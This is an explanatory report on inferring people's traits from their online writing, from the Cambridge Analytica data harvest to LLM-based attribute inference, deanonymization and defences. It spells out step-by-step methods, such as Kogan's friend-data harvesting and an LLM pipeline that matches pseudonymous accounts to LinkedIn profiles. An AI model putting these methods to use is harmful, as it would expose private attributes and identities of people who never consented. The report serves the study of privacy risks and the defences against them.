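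The company first discussed working with Stillwell, who refused to give it the myPersonality data, citing data protection, according to *Investigation into the use of data analytics in political campaigns* (2018), a report by the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office. The report also says that the academics claimed to predict traits accurately from as few as 68 Likes. In the 2013 paper, 68 is the median number of Likes per user, and the researchers did not present it as the minimum needed for accurate prediction.

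Aleksandr Kogan, another Cambridge academic, offered to do the work with an app of his own. In 2014 he set up a company, signed a contract with SCL and turned the app into one later known as "thisisyourdigitallife". His method, which the FTC describes as inspired by the earlier research, had an additional step:

1. A survey firm paid Americans a small sum to answer questions and give the app access to their Facebook data. Half of them refused at first. The app then assured people that it would not download their names or "any other identifiable information", but it collected their Facebook user IDs.
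2. Kogan used their answers and Likes to fit a model that predicted personality from Likes alone.
3. The app also collected the Likes of these people's Facebook friends, who had answered no questions. Kogan ran the model on them too, generally requiring at least ten Likes before he would trust a score.
4. He and the firm matched the results to voter records by name, date of birth and location.

According to the FTC, an app with about 250,000 to 270,000 users collected data on 50 to 65 million of their Facebook friends. Facebook estimated that the data covered up to 87 million people worldwide. Cambridge Analytica eventually received data on about 30 million US voters.

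Press reports in 2015 led Facebook to demand that Cambridge Analytica delete the data. The affair became a scandal in 2018, when the ICO searched the firm's offices and the firm went out of business. The ICO concluded that the firm had processed people's data unlawfully, and fined Facebook £500,000, the maximum under the law then in force. In 2019 the FTC found, in a case the firm did not contest, that Cambridge Analytica had used deception to collect the data, and ordered it to delete what it held. In July of that year, the FTC announced that Facebook had agreed to pay a $5 billion penalty to settle separate allegations that it had broken a 2012 privacy order.

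In a final letter to Parliament, the ICO (2020) reported that the firm had mostly used free, widely available software. Its models had some success on the people whose data had trained them, but their accuracy on new people "was likely much lower". The letter gives no figures. Some of the firm's staff doubted the predictions and worried about what its leaders were saying in public. Its marketing claimed more than 5,000 data points on each of 230 million American adults, which the ICO thought was probably an exaggeration.

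Sources disagree about Cambridge Analytica's role in the Brexit referendum. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (2024) says the firm was involved in the Vote Leave campaign. The UK Information Commissioner's Office, which examined the firm's servers and emails, found no involvement in the referendum beyond some early work on UK Independence Party membership data. The data Kogan supplied could not have been used in the referendum because it was about US voters.

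### Predicting a trait and changing a vote

Alexander Nix, the firm's chief executive, promoted its supposed success at swaying voters through their psychological vulnerabilities. Even if the firm could predict personality perfectly, a campaign would still need messages that work better on people with a particular personality, and those messages would have to change how people vote.

Prediction errors reduce any effect the messages have. Suppose a campaign has one advertisement for people above average in Openness and another for those below. If predicted and actual scores are normally distributed and have a correlation of 0.43, the campaign would send 64% of people the right advertisement and 36% the wrong one. If the wrong advertisement does as much harm as the right one does good, the campaign gets only 28% of the benefit it would get from knowing everyone's Openness exactly.

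Some evidence suggests that messages work better when they are matched to personality. *Utilizing Social Media Data for Psychoanalysis to Study Human Personality* (2019) describes a field experiment by Matz and colleagues on more than 3.5 million people, in which advertisements tailored to predicted personality changed what people bought. In politics, *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (2025) cites an earlier finding that people judge advertisements that fit their personality to be more persuasive. These effects may not extend to voting, since changing one's vote is a bigger step than buying a product, and calling an advertisement persuasive is a smaller step than either.

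Advertising of any kind seems to do little to change how people vote. One study cited in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found that campaign advertisements shifted vote choice by 0.7 percentage points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. According to *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), some later experiments with messages written by language models found that tailored messages did better than generic ones, while other large studies found little gain over a good generic message.

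Cambridge Analytica's records are not enough to establish whether campaigns used Kogan's data in the 2016 presidential election. The ICO suspected that they had used some of it, but could not determine which data, if any, went into a particular campaign.

### How access to Facebook data changed

Until 2014, an app could collect data about its users' friends unless the friends had changed their privacy settings. Irish regulators had raised concerns about this in audits in 2011 and 2012. In April 2014, Facebook announced a new version of its app interface that ended access to friends' data. The change applied to new apps immediately, but existing apps had a year to adapt, so Cambridge Analytica needed a partner who already had an app. In May 2014, Kogan asked to keep his wider access beyond that year. Facebook refused, but let his app keep collecting friends' data until the year ended.

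The new rule would have stopped Kogan from collecting most of his data. It would have hindered the 2013 Likes study less, because that study needed data only from people who had signed up. However, the ICO fined Facebook partly because even app users had not given sufficiently clear and informed consent.

Facebook later restricted advertisers as well. It no longer lets them target people by sexual orientation, according to *The Impact of Cloaking Digital Footprints on User Privacy and Personalization* (2023). But a company that already holds someone's Likes can still infer their orientation.

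## What large language models changed, 2023 to 2026

Researchers used to need many people whose trait they already knew before they could predict that trait from n-grams or Likes. Large language models remove this step. Developers train them to predict the next word in a large amount of text, and the models learn facts about places, jobs and schools along with patterns of style. Anyone can then give a model a stranger's comments and ask how old the writer is. This is called zero-shot prediction, because the model gets no labeled examples of the task.

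*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) describes a comment about getting stuck at an intersection while waiting for a "hook turn". The comment names no city, but GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, placed the writer in Melbourne, where hook turns are common. An n-gram classifier could do the same only if enough Melbourne writers in its training data had used the phrase. In another example, the writer remembers watching the 1969 moon landing in first grade. Working out the writer's age requires knowing how old first graders usually are and doing a subtraction, neither of which is possible from word counts.

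In their method, a program collects a person's comments and adds instructions that are the same for every profile. A single request asks the model to reason about the clues and give three ranked guesses for every attribute.

### The 2023 Reddit study

Staab's team tested nine models on 520 Reddit profiles containing 5,814 comments from 2012 to early 2016. GPT-4's first guess was right for 85.5% of the labels, and one of its three guesses was right for 95.2%. Smaller models did worse. Meta's Llama 2 scored 51% in its smallest version and 66% in its largest.

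| Attribute | Profiles with a scored label (of 520) | GPT-4's first guess correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 279 | 97.8 |
| Location | 232 | 86.2 |
| Relationship status | 165 | 91.5 |
| Age | 120 | 78.3 |
| Education | 115 | 67.8 |
| Occupation | 74 | 71.6 |
| Place of birth | 41 | 92.7 |
| Income | 40 | 62.5 |

The middle column shows how selective the test was. With eight attributes, 520 profiles have 4,160 possible labels. The researchers labeled the profiles themselves but could assign only 1,184 labels, and they scored GPT-4 on the 1,066 they were at least "quite certain" about. It got about 912 right, which is 22% of the 4,160. Its accuracy on the rest is unknown, but in those cases a human reader found too little evidence for a confident label. The researchers also drew the comments from 381 forums that they thought likely to reveal personal attributes, so a random set of Reddit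 users would probably have yielded even fewer labels.

The labels were also human judgments that the users had not confirmed. If the researchers and GPT-4 both mistook a woman for a man, the test counted GPT-4's answer as correct. Unlike GPT-4, the labelers could see which forum each comment came from and could search the web in hard cases. A second person labeled about a quarter of the data and agreed with the first on 222 of 246 labels. GPT-4 matched 92.7% of those 222. Some of its apparent errors may therefore be labeling mistakes, although the labels people agree on are probably also easier.

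A chatbot can also ask questions. Staab and colleagues had one copy of GPT-4 chat with a second copy, which played an invented person and was told not to reveal personal details. Over 224 conversations, the first copy worked out the person's location, age or sex 59.2% of the time. For ethical reasons, the team did not try this on real people.

### Comparisons with trained models

The PAN competitions allow a more direct comparison with older methods. The best English text system of 2018, trained on 3,000 labeled authors, predicted gender with 82.2% accuracy. Staab and colleagues gave GPT-4 the tweets of 1,900 authors from the same collection, and it predicted gender correctly for 90.2% of them. The gap is too large to be chance.

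However, the two systems were tested on different authors. Staab's team had no access to the official test set, so they sampled from the training set. This gave GPT-4 no obvious advantage, since they had not fitted it to those labels. But its original training data could have included some of the tweets, and the team checked only the Reddit comments for memorised text.

In a second comparison, Staab and colleagues used census records instead of writing. They took 1,000 records of New York residents born outside the United States and asked GPT-4 to guess one attribute from several others, such as place of birth from income, citizenship and area of residence. They compared its guesses with those of classifiers that combined many decision trees and were trained on about 100,000 other records. GPT-4 was nearly as accurate as the classifiers on place of birth, income and gender, but not on race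 or education. On all five attributes, it was more accurate than always guessing the most common answer. For some attributes, then, a profiler can skip collecting training data and lose little accuracy.

### What a profile costs

GPT-4 processed the 520 profiles in 27.5 minutes, with eight requests running at once. This cost about $20, or just under 4 cents per profile. Two researchers had spent 112 hours over a week labeling the same profiles, or about 13 minutes per profile. At the team's assumed rate of $20 an hour, their work would have cost about $2,250, or $4.30 per profile. The claim that GPT-4 was 100 times cheaper and 240 times faster therefore compares it with people, not with older software.

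A trained classifier can cost even less per profile. Agarwalla and Sayer (2026), in *Hidden Signals in Language*, applied simple classifiers to more than a million Reddit comments. But this approach required labeled authors and a separate model for each trait, and the predictions were weak. For gender, the easiest trait, the F1 score was 0.25 higher than for always guessing the most common answer. On a set with equal numbers of men and women, that would mean an F1 of about 0.59, compared with 0.50 for tossing a coin. They also tested only the most promising combinations of trait and forum.

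Staab and colleagues note that the price of GPT-4 soon fell by two-thirds, which would bring their cost to about 1.3 cents per profile. With newer models, the cost depends mainly on how much the model writes. Suppose a model costs $2 per million tokens (words or parts of words) it reads and $10 per million it writes. Reading a 3,000-token profile, about the longest in the 2023 study, and writing a 600-token answer would cost 1.2 cents. If the model first wrote 5,000 tokens of reasoning, the total would be about 6 cents.

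Having a model search the web for a person's identity is more expensive. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) paid $1 to $4 per profile in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*.

### Newer tests of attribute inference

Staab's team did not release the Reddit profiles it collected, so later researchers have often used a public dataset called SynthPAI. *AccretionLink* (2026) describes it as 7,823 comments from 300 invented people. Language models wrote the comments while playing these people. The invented profiles supply the correct labels, so researchers don't have to guess them, but machine-written comments may contain clearer clues than comments by real people.

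Reported scores on SynthPAI differ widely between studies. *GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4o, OpenAI's successor to GPT-4, was right 88.7% of the time when it guessed directly from a person's comments. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports 70.6% for the same model and 67.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Khan's team used a filtered set of 700 labels and accepted any compatible answer, such as an age range that included the right age, which probably explains much of the 18-point gap. The 88.7% is therefore not evidence of progress since GPT-4's 85.5% in 2023.

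Khan and colleagues also tested GPT-4o on 208 real Reddit users who had displayed their age and sex next to their usernames. The users supplied these labels themselves, which avoids the main weakness of the 2023 study. The researchers filtered out comments that directly revealed either attribute. GPT-4o was right 92.1% of the time over the two attributes and 93.8% for sex, though it failed on seven users whose comment histories were too long for it to read at once. I find this the most convincing of the accuracy results, at least for people who write a lot, since the users averaged 450 comments each. But Gjurković's trained models had also predicted gender from Reddit comments with more than 90% accuracy, so for gender the language model's main advantage may be that it needs no labelled examples.

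Khan's own system, which was somewhat less accurate, links each guess to the posts behind it. It cited only about 3% of a typical user's posts. Given only the cited posts, GPT-4o was right 51.9% of the time, compared with 7.5% when given the same number of random posts. The 7.5% figure is so low that the model must often have given no usable answer, since guessing everyone's sex at random would do better. Unlike a method based on word counts, a language model can rely on a few revealing remarks.

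It does much worse when it has little text and few such remarks. Tsaprazlis, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *SPARC*, gave models about 200 words from one podcast speaker and a sample from another, and asked whether the speakers were the same sex. With the cut-off set so that same-sex and different-sex pairs were misjudged equally often, GPT-5-mini was wrong 37.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Results for age group were close to chance. But the speakers' ages had been inferred from their voices by software, and human listeners agreed with it on only 64% of a sample, so wrong labels may partly explain this.

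### Personality

Language models have been less impressive at predicting personality. In *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users* (2023), Peters and Matz gave people's Facebook posts to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and compared the models' scores with the users' own test results. The correlation averaged 0.29 over the Big Five traits. Even with the best rescaling, the typical error would be only about 4% smaller than if everyone were given the average score. Schwartz's trained models had done better on Facebook posts ten years earlier, with correlations of 0.31 to 0.42.

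Later results vary widely. According to *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026), Piastra and Catellani obtained correlations of about 0.25 to 0.40 using GPT-4, and the model's stated confidence was a poor indicator of whether it was right. *Mind Reading or Misreading?* (2025) reviews one study with average correlations of about 0.44 and another in which only Agreeableness showed a moderate correlation (0.25). In *Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models*, Marengo and Settanni (2025) used two years of posts by 1,214 Italian Facebook users and concluded that combining several inferences about a person makes the result more reliable.

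Wright and colleagues had more success in *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text* (2026). Their models predicted participants' personalities from streams of thought and daily video diaries at least as accurately as the people closest to the participants did, according to the University of Michigan's *Say what's on your mind, and AI can tell*. People probably reveal more of themselves in a diary than in a Facebook post, which could explain the better results.

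Training on the task still seems to help. *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* found, in a large sample of written answers, that zero-shot models agreed least with people's self-reports and customised models agreed more.

### Misjudging a 17-year-old

In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (October 2026), Lee tested six models on three handwritten exam answers to a question about happiness. The writers were a 17-year-old man, a 28-year-old woman and a 45-year-old man. The youngest wrote formally and hedged often, and the oldest wrote about hockey tickets.

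In the main test, the models had to match the three answers to the three writers. In another test, they estimated the ages without seeing the options. Lee counted an estimate for the 17-year-old as correct if it was within three years of 17 or was a range that included 17.

| Model | Matches correct (%) | Average stated confidence when matching (%) | Estimates of the 17-year-old's age correct (%) |
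|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94 | 67 | 26 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76 | 87 | 33 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63 | 64 | 17 |
| Grok 4.5 | 35 | 73 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 25 | 86 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23 | 88 | 0 |

Three of the models did no better than the 33% accuracy expected from random matching. They attributed the teenager's answer to one of the adults in 81 to 90% of sessions, apparently because they associated formal writing with age. Context could also mislead a good model. Claude Fable 5's accuracy fell from 94% to 69% when Lee mentioned that the answers came from a community-college biology final.

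Lee ran 1,081 sessions, but with only three writers. The results therefore measure how consistently each model judges these three texts, not how often it misjudges people in general, and Lee warns against treating the figures as error rates. Each answer was under 60 words, and Lee chose this set because it ran against stereotype. No people tried the same task, so it is unclear whether they would do better. The study gives a reason to distrust a model's stated confidence, since GPT-4o and Grok 4.5 tended to report higher confidence when they were wrong.

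### From a profile to a person

A list of attributes can help to identify someone who posts under a false name. Lermen and colleagues tested this with 987 people who had linked their LinkedIn profiles from their accounts on Hacker News, a technology forum. The team removed the links, names and other direct identifiers, then tried to find each person's account among about 89,000 others:

1. A language model summarises what each account reveals about its owner.
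2. A search program turns the summaries into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and finds the 100 accounts closest to each LinkedIn profile.
3. A language model picks the likeliest of the 100, or none.
4. A stronger model checks the match and gives a confidence score, and the system discards matches below a chosen score.

Because the system can decline to answer, measuring its performance requires two numbers. Recall is the share of people with a matching account whom it identifies correctly. Precision is the share of its answers that are correct. At 90% precision, the system reached 68.3% recall with 1,000 candidate accounts and 55.2% with all 89,000. The second result means that, for every 1,000 people, the system matched about 552 correctly and 61 incorrectly, and left 387 unmatched. An older method, which compared lists of details such as employers, cities and schools, reached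 0.1% recall at the same precision. The search step without the later reasoning reached about 26%.

These people were probably easier to find than most because they had not tried to hide who they were. They also all had accounts to find. In a real search, many people would have no account, and each of them would add another chance of a false match. Lermen and colleagues estimated this effect on a different task, matching Reddit users' older comments to their newer ones. If only one user in 10,000 had a match, they estimated that recall at 90% precision would be about 9%.

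People who write more are also easier to match. In a third test, the team matched users across Reddit film forums using only their opinions of films. At 90% precision, recall was 3.1% for people who had mentioned one film in both places and 48.1% for those who had mentioned ten or more.

### Defences

Removing personal details before posting gives only partial protection. Staab and colleagues used a commercial tool to black out places, ages, organisations and similar details in the Reddit comments they studied. GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from 86% to about 55%, but no further, because clues such as local slang remained.

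Yan and colleagues used language models to remove clues to an author's attributes from text. In their method, TRACE, one model tries to infer an attribute and explains which clues it used, and another rewrites those parts of the text. They repeat this several times. On SynthPAI, GPT-4o's rewrites cut Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 67.5% to 34.7%, with a moderate loss of meaning and readability.

Rewriting protected location better than income. In tests with a version of Llama 2, it cut accuracy in guessing location from 74% to 7%, but in guessing income only from 51% to 41%. There are thousands of possible places but only a few income brackets, so a model can often guess the right bracket with few clues.

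Yan's team also tried ending comments with a string of text that makes a model refuse to answer. This reduced the accuracy of several open models to nearly zero, but finding such a string requires access to the model's internal probabilities, and an attacker who noticed the string could delete it.

Models sometimes refuse without such help. In 2023, Google's models refused 10.7% of Staab's requests and Anthropic's 2.8%, while Meta's refused none. GPT-5.6 Sol declined to match the writers in 15 of Lee's sessions, sometimes on the grounds that one can't reliably infer age or gender from an anonymous writing sample. Lermen and colleagues doubt that refusals can stop their kind of attack, because each step looks like an ordinary request to summarise, search or rank.
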